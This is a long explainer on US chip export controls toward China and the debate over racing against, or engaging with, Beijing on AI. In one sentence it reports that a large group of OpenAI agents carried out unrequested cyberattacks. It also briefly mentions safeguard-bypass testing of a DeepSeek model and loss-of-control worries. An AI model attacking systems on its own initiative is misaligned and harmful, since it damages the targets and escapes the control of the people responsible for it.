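# US-China cooperation on AI: chip exports, engagement and the arms race argument

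## The chips, the export rules and what the argument is about

The United States and China lead in advanced artificial intelligence. Since 2022 the US government has tried to slow China's progress by restricting its supply of AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Politicians, companies and researchers disagree about whether the two countries can also agree to slow or steady their competition. Some think any such agreement would mainly help China. Others expect that, without one, each country will keep building systems faster than anyone can make them safe. Much of the disagreement is about chips because governments can stop them at a border more easily than anything else needed to build AI.

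### Why chips

A conventional processor runs a few streams of instructions at high speed, while an AI chip does a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Almost all the work of an AI model is arithmetic of this kind. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time until the model's predictions improve, and every adjustment takes more arithmetic. Running the finished model also takes arithmetic for each word it produces. The amount of calculation available to a developer is called compute, and it depends mainly on how many AI chips the developer can use and how good they are.

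Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, is a Californian company that began in 1993 with graphics chips for computer games. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces its move into AI to 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph. Demand has since grown very large. The International Energy Agency counted more than $400 billion of capital investment by five large technology companies in 2025 and expected a further rise of 75% in 2026.

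Very few firms can make such chips. Each one contains billions of transistors and needs scarce high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Washington has a lot of leverage because there are so few suppliers and nearly all are in the United States or allied countries. Under the foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over foreign-made chips if American technology went into making them, even if the chips have never been in the United States.

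Ideas are much harder to control than chips. A better training method can spread through a published paper or an engineer who changes employers, and copying it costs almost nothing. A chip sits in one building at a time and draws power there. Officials can also measure its performance. US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. A regulator can use a measure like this to limit the performance of each chip and the combined total.

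The US government once tried to control trained models as well as hardware. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that added a control on the weights of certain advanced models. The government never enforced the rule, and formally withdrew most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

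Chip export controls have a weak point because companies can rent compute instead of buying chips. A data centre in Malaysia can sell computing time over the internet to a customer in Shanghai without any chip crossing a border.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The Biden administration introduced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. As the Bureau of Industry and Security later summarised them, they restricted advanced AI chips and transactions for supercomputers, as well as equipment for making advanced chips. Without the equipment restrictions, the ban on chips would have encouraged Chinese factories to make their own. The bureau's reasons were largely military. It listed electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming among the uses of AI, along with mass surveillance.

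Nvidia responded with slower versions of its chips that came in under the limits, so in October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) redrew the limits to cover those as well. As the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) explains, the tighter rules have also required exporters since November 2023 to get a licence to send advanced chips to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the firm buys through a foreign office and takes delivery elsewhere. In December 2024, the Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the controls on chipmaking equipment and added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on.

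Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market, keeping it weak enough to comply with the 2023 limits. The Trump administration restricted it anyway in April 2025, then reversed itself in July and began issuing licences to approved buyers. The reversal did little for sales at first. Fortune (2025) reported in late August that a few Chinese customers had received licences, but that Nvidia's second-quarter results included no revenue from H20 sales to China.

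President Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025, and in December he went considerably further, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is much stronger than the H20, though a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained off limits. The US government would take 25% of the proceeds. Trump called the payment a tariff, and it works like one because the government collects it as the chips pass through the United States on their way to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

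### The January 2026 rule

The legal basis for these sales is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026. Until then, the bureau reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it refused them unless the applicant could show a strong reason for approval. The new rule moved some chips to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must fall below 21,000 TPP and exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both meet these limits.

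The conditions show how closely a government can track compute. A company may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take up factory capacity that American customers need. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips to confirm that they match the application. The buyer must screen its users, and the application must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. This seems to prevent a repeat of the H20, since a company cannot now design a new chip to fall just under the ceiling.

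US permission for the chip sales was easier to get than Chinese permission. Nvidia obtained a first licence for a small number of H200s in February, but Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether China would let them in. By May the US government had approved the sale of 272,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026). About ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, held licences for the H200, but TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that no chips had shipped.

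Beijing partly relented over the summer. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought it wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training capacity while still aiming to supply itself in the long run. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under China's own case-by-case import licences.

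Then, on 17 November, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China. This was Nvidia's own choice, as the government had not withdrawn its approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Kress was standing in for Jensen Huang, who had resigned the week before amid scrutiny of his ties to a businesswoman who once ran Megaspeed. Officials in Washington suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, of diverting Nvidia's products to China. Nvidia reinstated Huang before the end of the month.

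### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years, Chinese companies could lawfully avoid the export rules by renting chips instead of buying them. The bureau advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A supplier therefore needed a licence to deliver an advanced chip to a Chinese company's premises in Malaysia, but the company could rent the same chip from a Malaysian data centre without one.

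An interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of that gap. "Interim final" means that the rule is already binding, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. About 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling would add up to that much, whereas training a frontier model, one at or near the most capable level of its time, takes many thousands. The rule adds together data centres that work as a linked whole, so companies cannot avoid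 the threshold by splitting the work between sites. Those already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, countries where the bureau sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. The main exemptions are for companies with US headquarters, which don't need the five-country licences if they file monthly reports, and for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which the remote-access control doesn't cover (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

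*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) gives the rule's purpose as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" has been the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general since September 2026.) The rule's own text, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), states more bluntly that it aims to "undermine the ability" of companies in the listed countries to train advanced models on American chips.

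The bureau added, very unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to act. This reflected a dispute inside the administration over how far to press China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting late against Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi, on the day the rule came out. The chip rules and the diplomacy were therefore already affecting each other. China's foreign ministry objects to the controls as a whole. Four days before the rule, it complained that Washington stretches the idea of national security too far, according to Global Times' *China opposes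 US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

### What companies may sell to China now

Taken together, the January and November rules leave the following position in early December 2026.

| Transaction | US rule |
|---|---|
| H200-class or weaker controlled chips, shipped from the United States to a buyer in China | Licence needed; case-by-case review, with the conditions above |
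| The same chips, re-exported to China from a third country | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| Stronger chips, such as the Blackwell series | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| Controlled chips for a Chinese company's own sites outside China | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| Controlled chips for a data centre anywhere that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence needed since 19 November 2026 |

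Congress may tighten the export rules further. The House has passed a bill that would extend the export-control law to remote access to chips, and senators have proposed letting Congress review chip export licences and requiring the Commerce Department to track where chips go.

### Racing, engagement and "kumbaya"

Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, told Huang at a hearing on 3 December 2026 that the contest to control machine intelligence will have a winner and that "losing this race is not an option," according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). If officials in Beijing believe the same, each country has a reason to hurry. This pressure is called race dynamics, in which each rival moves faster and takes more risk because it expects the other to do so. A government can feel this pressure even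 if it would prefer a slower pace or is wrong about what the other is doing.

Engagement means dealing with a rival through official or unofficial talks, exchanges and agreements rather than isolating it. It can be anything from a meeting of scientists to a treaty with inspectors. It does not have to include trade in chips, so a person can consistently want more talks with Beijing and fewer chip exports to China.

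In American politics, "kumbaya", from the spiritual that became a campfire song, is a put-down for cooperation that supposedly rests on goodwill alone. The criticism is fair when a proposal asks each government to take the other's word, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that both governments could verify and would keep out of self-interest. Much of the disagreement is about whether such an agreement is possible for AI.

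Four positions have formed. The first group wants to keep China behind by denying it compute. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, argues that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. The second group would sell chips under licence and keep talking, because they think sales preserve American influence while restrictions could hand a protected market to the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Huang defends this view in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The third group considers cooperation unavoidable, because some of the dangers of advanced AI would reach both countries whichever of them built it. The fourth wants the United States to secure a lead first and then bargain from it. The groups disagree about whether dealing with China can reduce the pressure to race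 or only helps a rival.

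## The case for keeping China behind

People who want to deny China advanced chips usually reason as follows. Leading in AI will soon give a country overwhelming military and economic power. China has the engineers, money and electricity to compete, but not enough compute. Its government would use powerful AI to repress its own people and dominate other countries, and the United States could not rely on a promise from Beijing to hold back. Washington should therefore keep China short of chips while it still can. Some add that a comfortable lead would give American developers time to make AI safe.

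Dario Amodei has made this case in a series of essays since January 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an earlier version of it in 2024, mainly in *The free world must prevail*, one of the essays in his series *Situational Awareness*. They agree on most of the argument but not on how much depends on chips.

### What a lead would be worth

Amodei expects AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers doing decades of military research in a few years. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq's army was about as large as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and Aschenbrenner puts the dead at 292 for the coalition and 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence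 could be just as decisive.

One objection is that nuclear weapons let a weaker country deter a stronger one. Aschenbrenner replies that better sensors could find the quietest submarines, and that tiny drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces before it used them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei is less sure that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

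In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model turns into military domination, and why factories, minerals and alliances would stop mattering. The Gulf War doesn't really answer these questions, because the coalition arrived with its weapons built and its crews trained. A country with better AI would still have to turn new designs into equipment. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to make that quick, but this is a second forecast in addition to the first.

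Hacking is a better example, because a model can attack computers as soon as it is trained. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

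### Why chips

Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks. He thought R1 made chip controls more important, though many people concluded that the controls had failed. When training becomes cheaper, he argued, companies put the savings into smarter models instead of buying fewer chips, because a smarter model is worth so much more. He expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips.

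DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei accepted that China could get that many through a mixture of legal purchases and smuggling, but he thought a $10 billion trade would be hard to hide, let alone a $100 billion one. He therefore saw two possible outcomes. If China obtained millions of chips, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might then pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it did not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, they might be able to make that lead last.

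A year later Amodei added that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the decisive period for AI would probably fall within those years. Selling chips now would therefore help China when it mattered most. He dismisses Huang's view that sales help America win by spreading American technology. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor that Washington could control.

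Aschenbrenner was much less confident about chips. In 2024 he thought China could make good enough chips with older manufacturing methods and build power stations faster than the United States. He thought China could then steal the best training methods from American companies, whose security he considered very poor. He supported the chip controls but thought it more urgent to protect those companies from spies.

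So far Amodei has been closer to right about China's own production. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's chips would provide only 4% of the total processing performance of Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Yet the company put the best American models only "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. It blames the small gap on smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic thinks the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped all three, so those who want to keep China behind are mostly arguing for a lead that the United States does not yet have.

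Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome because it competes with Chinese open-source models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing made this point in September 2026, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). This interest is a reason to check the company's figures against other sources, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

### Why a promise would not be enough

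Dictators today need large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both think AI could remove this limit. It could read everyone's messages and pick out the disloyal, while robots did the work of police and soldiers. Aschenbrenner concludes that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never fall, because nobody would be able to stage a coup or join an uprising.

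Amodei considers the Chinese Communist Party the most dangerous potential user of such tools because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a surveillance state that already uses AI against the Uyghurs. He says he bears China no ill will and that the Chinese people would probably suffer most. He also worries about democratic governments and AI companies, and would ban democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

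The case for keeping China behind mixes the fear that it will dominate other countries with the fear that its government will repress its own people. A lead helps more with the first. Staying ahead may be enough to prevent domination, but the Chinese government could repress its people with models a year or two behind the best. Chip controls might delay that, or limit how widely the police could use AI, but they wouldn't prevent it.

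Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a US-China AI safety treaty "fanciful" because each government would have too much to gain by cheating. Late in the Cold War, Washington and Moscow could cut their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads. If either had secretly built more, the other could still have destroyed it in return. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a government that secretly broke its promise to hold back could win outright, and any government worried enough about AI to sign would understand this.

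This is a better argument than simple distrust of Beijing, because an American government would face the same temptation. But it depends on the earlier claim that a short lead is decisive. If it takes years to turn better AI into military power, the other country has time to notice the cheating and respond, and an agreement becomes easier to keep.

Amodei has become more open to international agreements on AI, and now objects mainly to promises that can't be verified. In January 2026 he said he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but made an exception for biological weapons, arguing that dictatorships don't want bioterrorism either. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan to slow AI development whose third step was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November, he wanted Washington to pursue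 safety talks with China while keeping the chip controls, but still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". On 7 December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support a pause if it were global and verifiable and included China.

Chinese officials and scholars did not take the September plan as an offer. The commerce ministry called it proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", Stan reported. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Amodei would presumably answer that both are necessary, but Beijing has little reason to help with a slowdown meant to leave it behind.

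### Agreement in Congress

At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing with Huang on 3 December 2026, the senior Republican, Tim Scott, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, largely agreed on chips. Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut," and called the issue a rare example of bipartisanship. Warren said she had not met "a single American, Democrat or Republican" who wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States, according to Hendrix's transcript. She accused Huang of lying to justify his sales to China and blamed the Trump administration for allowing them.

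The agreement is firmest on stopping smuggling and closing loopholes in the existing rules, which were Scott's main complaints. It may not extend to what American companies should do with a lead. Scott's opening statement was about winning, sovereignty and "dominance", and he did not mention any danger from AI itself. Warren wants to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for that in the next Congress.

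Supporters of keeping China behind have different reasons for wanting a lead. Those who mainly fear Chinese power want it for its own sake and think a slowdown would throw it away. Leavy (2026) took that view of Amodei's September proposal in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. For people who mainly fear unsafe AI, the reason to have a lead is that it would let the leader slow down. Amodei has both fears and admits that they conflict, because taking time to build AI carefully makes it harder to stay ahead of authoritarian countries.

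The two concerns were once less closely connected in Washington. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, policy discussions in 2021 and 2022 began with the misuse of advanced AI in general and then narrowed to China. After that, the two groups could support the same chip controls without agreeing on why the US should stay ahead.

### Would the leader use the time for safety?

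Aschenbrenner argues that a longer lead would give American developers time to make AI safe. With a lead of two months, they could not stop to fix a dangerous model without risking that China would overtake them, but with two years they could delay for six months at a critical point and still be ahead. He would also offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Amodei likewise writes of a buffer that democracies could use to build AI more carefully. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that a country two years ahead might use six months of that lead for safety.

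A close race probably makes developers less careful. Anthropic expects companies under pressure to release models with less testing, and governments to put off regulation for fear of falling behind. It also doubts that Chinese developers would be careful if they led, noting that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These percentages measure misuse by customers, so they are weak evidence about whether a developer could keep control of a far more capable system.

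A lead over China makes it possible to slow down, but somebody still has to decide to do it. The several frontier developers in the United States compete with one another as well as with China. Even with China two years behind, Anthropic would lose customers to OpenAI if it slowed down alone. The companies would have to slow down together, by agreement or because a law required it. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government help. In January 2026 he hoped for a common legal framework, but wrote that there was so much money in AI that even the simplest measures were struggling to pass. By early December, Congress had still not passed a law requiring developers to slow down.

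A government would find the choice hard too. If a small lead can become permanent, each month spent on safety could mean losing a great deal. Officials would have to judge how far behind China was, probably from poor information, and their advisers would disagree about how much of the lead they could safely give up. Scott and others who want the lead for its own sake would have strong reason to object.

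Some developers began to slow down a little in 2026. Amodei argued for doing so in a September essay because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thought that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, which is a real setback for a company but a small fraction of the time he hopes for. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had responded favourably to the September plan and that Amodei's company was winning the commercial race at the time. Karpf doubted that the industry should be allowed to police itself. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month,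 wrote more harshly that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself, in a post quoted in Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026).

Many safety measures may not need a large lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, estimated that the concrete proposals then under discussion would set the United States back by perhaps 1% or 2% in the race, when it had about ten times as much compute as China. If that is roughly right, the United States could have adopted them and stayed ahead, and fear of China was a poor reason to refuse. A year's delay would set it back far more, and the size of the lead matters much only for delays on that scale.

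Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for limits on advanced AI, calls the strategy a delusion. He argues that researchers are closer to building AI that outperforms people than to knowing how to control it, so neither country would be in charge at the end of a race. Bauschard similarly asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else. Amodei replies that it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

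Much therefore depends on how long it would take to learn to control such systems, and nobody knows. If two years of careful work would be enough, a two-year lead could be extremely valuable, provided American companies used the time for that work. If the work takes ten years, China would catch up long before it was finished, and the United States would need China to slow down as well.

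## The case for selling chips to China

Jensen Huang also wants the United States to lead in AI, but he thinks refusing to sell chips to China makes that lead harder to keep. If Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips, he argues, they will write their software for American hardware, and other countries that adopt their work will want American hardware too. If Washington keeps Nvidia out, Huawei will get the Chinese market and may eventually sell its chips worldwide. He thinks China could build strong AI anyway, because it has the engineers, the electricity and plenty of older chips. To make AI safer, he wants American and Chinese researchers to discuss what nobody should use it for.

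Dwarkesh Patel challenged Huang on all of this for more than half an hour on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026, saying he was undecided and would play devil's advocate. According to The Transcript Desk's *Jensen Huang*, Patel began with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems, and repeatedly asked whether it would threaten American security if the Chinese government had the chips to train and run such a model.

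### The American AI stack

A "stack" is the set of layers a technology needs to work. Huang counts five in AI, with energy at the bottom, chips above it and applications at the top. He wants American companies to lead in every layer, and he accuses supporters of chip controls of sacrificing chipmakers to help the companies that build models.

The Trump administration has a similar aim. Werbach (2025) explains in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that Biden's officials tried to delay China's most advanced AI. Trump's officials kept some restrictions but were more interested in spreading American AI infrastructure, even to Chinese users. They expected this to help American companies innovate and to preserve Washington's leverage. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wanted as much of the world's AI use as possible to come from "American models running on American hardware".

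Selling chips to Chinese developers achieves only half of that. When Alibaba trains its own model on H200s, only the hardware is American. David Sacks, another Trump adviser, argues more ambitiously that American chips, models and applications form one package, so a country that adopts the chips tends to adopt the rest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, thinks this is wrong, because in China Nvidia's chips would run Chinese models for Chinese applications.

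The policy makes more sense for countries that have to buy most of their AI from abroad. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), Huang argues that if Chinese developers build a rival platform while the rest of the world is adopting AI, that platform will spread. His case for selling to China is therefore partly about customers in India, Africa and the Middle East.

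### Would Chinese developers depend on American tools?

Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a set of software tools the company has developed over many years. Code written for CUDA needs extra work before it runs well on another company's chips. Huang described a feedback loop to Stratechery in which more chips in use attract more developers, whose work makes the chips more useful, so Nvidia sells more of them. He says that half of the world's AI developers are in China and that the United States should not give them up. He compares CUDA to x86 and Arm, the chip designs behind most personal computers and phones, which customers rarely abandon because switching is difficult.

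Patel doubted that this would hold Chinese companies for long. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China, but Chinese companies learned to make competing ones. Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang replied, "We are not a car," and said that moving a model to other chips takes a lot of work. Both may be right, because a small start-up might stay with CUDA for years to avoid that work, while a large developer can pay engineers to do it. Mowshowitz expects AI to make the job easier.

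The Chinese government is a bigger obstacle to Huang's plan. It wants the country to make its own chips, and Mowshowitz expects it to restrict Nvidia whenever Nvidia's sales threaten Huawei's. Beijing held up the first H200 deliveries for months. When Nvidia reinstated Huang in November, Chinese state-backed media again called for self-reliance, according to *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026).

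Washington's reversals over the H20, and Nvidia's decision to stop selling the H200, have given Chinese companies more reasons to prepare for losing access to American chips. Washington could use China's dependence on these chips mainly by threatening to cut off supply, but each threat gives China another reason to stop relying on them.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post suggested that China would have less reason to attack Taiwan if it relied on Nvidia chips made there, a benefit that Huang did not mention. The benefit might be large, but it too would require Beijing to accept a dependence that it is trying to escape.

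Dependence on CUDA also would not stop anyone from using AI to attack. Patel asked how it would help the United States if a Chinese company built the next Mythos first, but on Nvidia's chips. Huang agreed that this would not be good. Patel then asked how American hardware would stop such a company from launching attacks, and Huang answered, "There's no guarantee either way."

### Would a lost market strengthen Huawei?

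Huang says the controls have already helped China's chip industry. By April 2026, Huawei had just finished its best year, several other Chinese chip companies had gone public, and Nvidia had lost its large share of the Chinese market. He worries most about Chinese open models, whose weights anyone can download. If their developers tuned them for Huawei's chips, other countries would have a reason to buy those chips. Huang thinks American policy drove the US telecommunications industry out of most of the world in much the same way, though Mowshowitz rejects the comparison.

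Patel replied that Huawei's chips would have to be good enough to export. Controls on chipmaking equipment have kept Chinese factories at a manufacturing generation called 7 nanometres, while Nvidia is moving towards 1.6. A model would have to suit Huawei's chips extraordinarily well to run better on them than on hardware several generations newer. Huang answered that manufacturing is only part of what makes a chip good. He said the transistors in Nvidia's Blackwell chips are about 75% better than those in its older Hopper chips, which include the H200, but that Blackwell is 50 times better overall because of its design, software and networking. This is a good answer to Patel, but Huawei would still need to match Nvidia in those three areas, which are Nvidia's main strengths.

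There is also a shortage of AI chips, and Mowshowitz argues that Nvidia and Huawei can each sell every one they make. If so, an Nvidia chip sold in China takes no customer from Huawei and only moves computing power there from somewhere else. The January 2026 rule is meant to protect American customers from this, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips. Huang could reply that a protected market encourages investors to build Chinese factories now, before Huawei can fill its orders. His argument would also be stronger if the shortage ended and the two companies had to compete for buyers.

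Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery and agreed with Huang in 2025, thought Washington should have controlled chipmaking equipment, which is easier to track, instead of chips. Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, notes that hardly anyone now argues against the equipment controls, and thinks there would be no debate about selling chips if those controls had not worked so well. The equipment controls also weaken Huang's warning, because Huawei can't do much with a protected market if it can't get the machines to make many more good chips.

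### Does China already have enough compute?

Huang told Patel that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of compute, which China already had in abundance. Chinese factories make 60% of the world's mainstream chips, he said, and China has so much electricity that some data centres are powered but empty. AI work can be divided among many chips, so a developer could make up for using older chips by using four or ten times as many. He considers 7-nanometre chips roughly equal to Hopper, the generation that developers used to train most of today's models. He also thinks that most progress in AI has come from better algorithms, and that China has plenty of people to invent them.

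The 60% figure is misleading, because most mainstream chips are not made for AI. Patel cites estimates that China has about a tenth as much AI compute as the United States, and notes that DeepSeek's founder has complained of a shortage. Smith asks why AI companies pay Nvidia so much that it earns up to $120 billion a year in profit if cheap older chips would be good enough. He also quotes Huang saying that Chinese researchers write clever algorithms because they are "limited in compute". ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* adds that researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

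The point about electricity weakens Huang's case. If China has powered buildings that lack only chips, it could use every chip Nvidia sold it straight away, while an American developer might have to wait for a power connection first.

Patel's main argument was that extra compute makes hacking more dangerous in two ways. First, it helps a developer train a capable model sooner. Anthropic reached that capability first, with Mythos, and could hold the model back while American companies fixed their software. That might not have been possible if a Chinese company had had more chips. Second, it lets a developer run more copies of the finished model, and a million automated hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand.

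Huang said that China had long passed the amount of compute needed for such attacks. Even if he is right, his point covers only whether China can train the model, not how many copies it can run. Patel said he wasn't claiming there was a threshold, only that "any marginal compute is helpful". Huang wanted him to admit in return that any extra sale helps the American technology industry. When Patel asked him directly whether supplying a rival with more compute was at least a potential downside, Huang talked about the downside of losing the Chinese market.

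His argument might have been stronger if he had questioned how much hacking matters. ChinaTalk sides with Patel on most points but doubts that even a much better Mythos could decide a war. It expects the advantage to fade quickly as opponents adapt, for example by cutting important networks off from the internet. This makes chip sales look less dangerous for armed forces, though hospitals and banks can't disconnect so easily. It also means a lead of a few months is valuable mainly if defenders use it to prepare.

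Krishnan thought he could predict anyone's reaction to the interview from whether they expected the leading companies to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) within a few years. People who expect slower progress have more reason to care about market share in the 2030s and less reason to fear what China might do with extra chips next year. Mowshowitz accepts that these expectations matter, but he thinks Mythos was already dangerous enough to refute Huang's argument.

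Few people have defended Huang in detail. Mowshowitz considered a reply by Ed Elson the most serious attempt, but it did not persuade him. He quotes Dean Ball, lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, who thought Huang had mostly failed. But Ball also regretted that American AI policy had become a "monoculture" on export controls, and said it is almost impossible for young researchers who oppose the controls to be taken seriously. Some good arguments for selling chips may therefore never have been written.

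### Should the researchers talk?

Huang told Patel it was "essential" that American and Chinese AI researchers talk to each other, and that the two countries try to agree on what not to use AI for. He thinks treating China as an enemy has prevented this. When Patel asked why a model that can break into American software shouldn't count as a weapon, Huang began his answer by calling for dialogue. Patel preferred that the US keep a lead and use it to fix the software, which would help even if China broke an agreement.

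Mowshowitz also wants talks, but he asks how anyone would check that China was keeping an agreement about hacking. Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, so North Korea could use them for attacks even if Beijing kept its word. He thinks agreeing not to build a dangerous capability would be easier than building it and promising not to use it. ChinaTalk calls Huang's proposal "willfully naïve", noting that Barack Obama tried to agree limits on hacking with Xi Jinping and the truce lasted perhaps three months.

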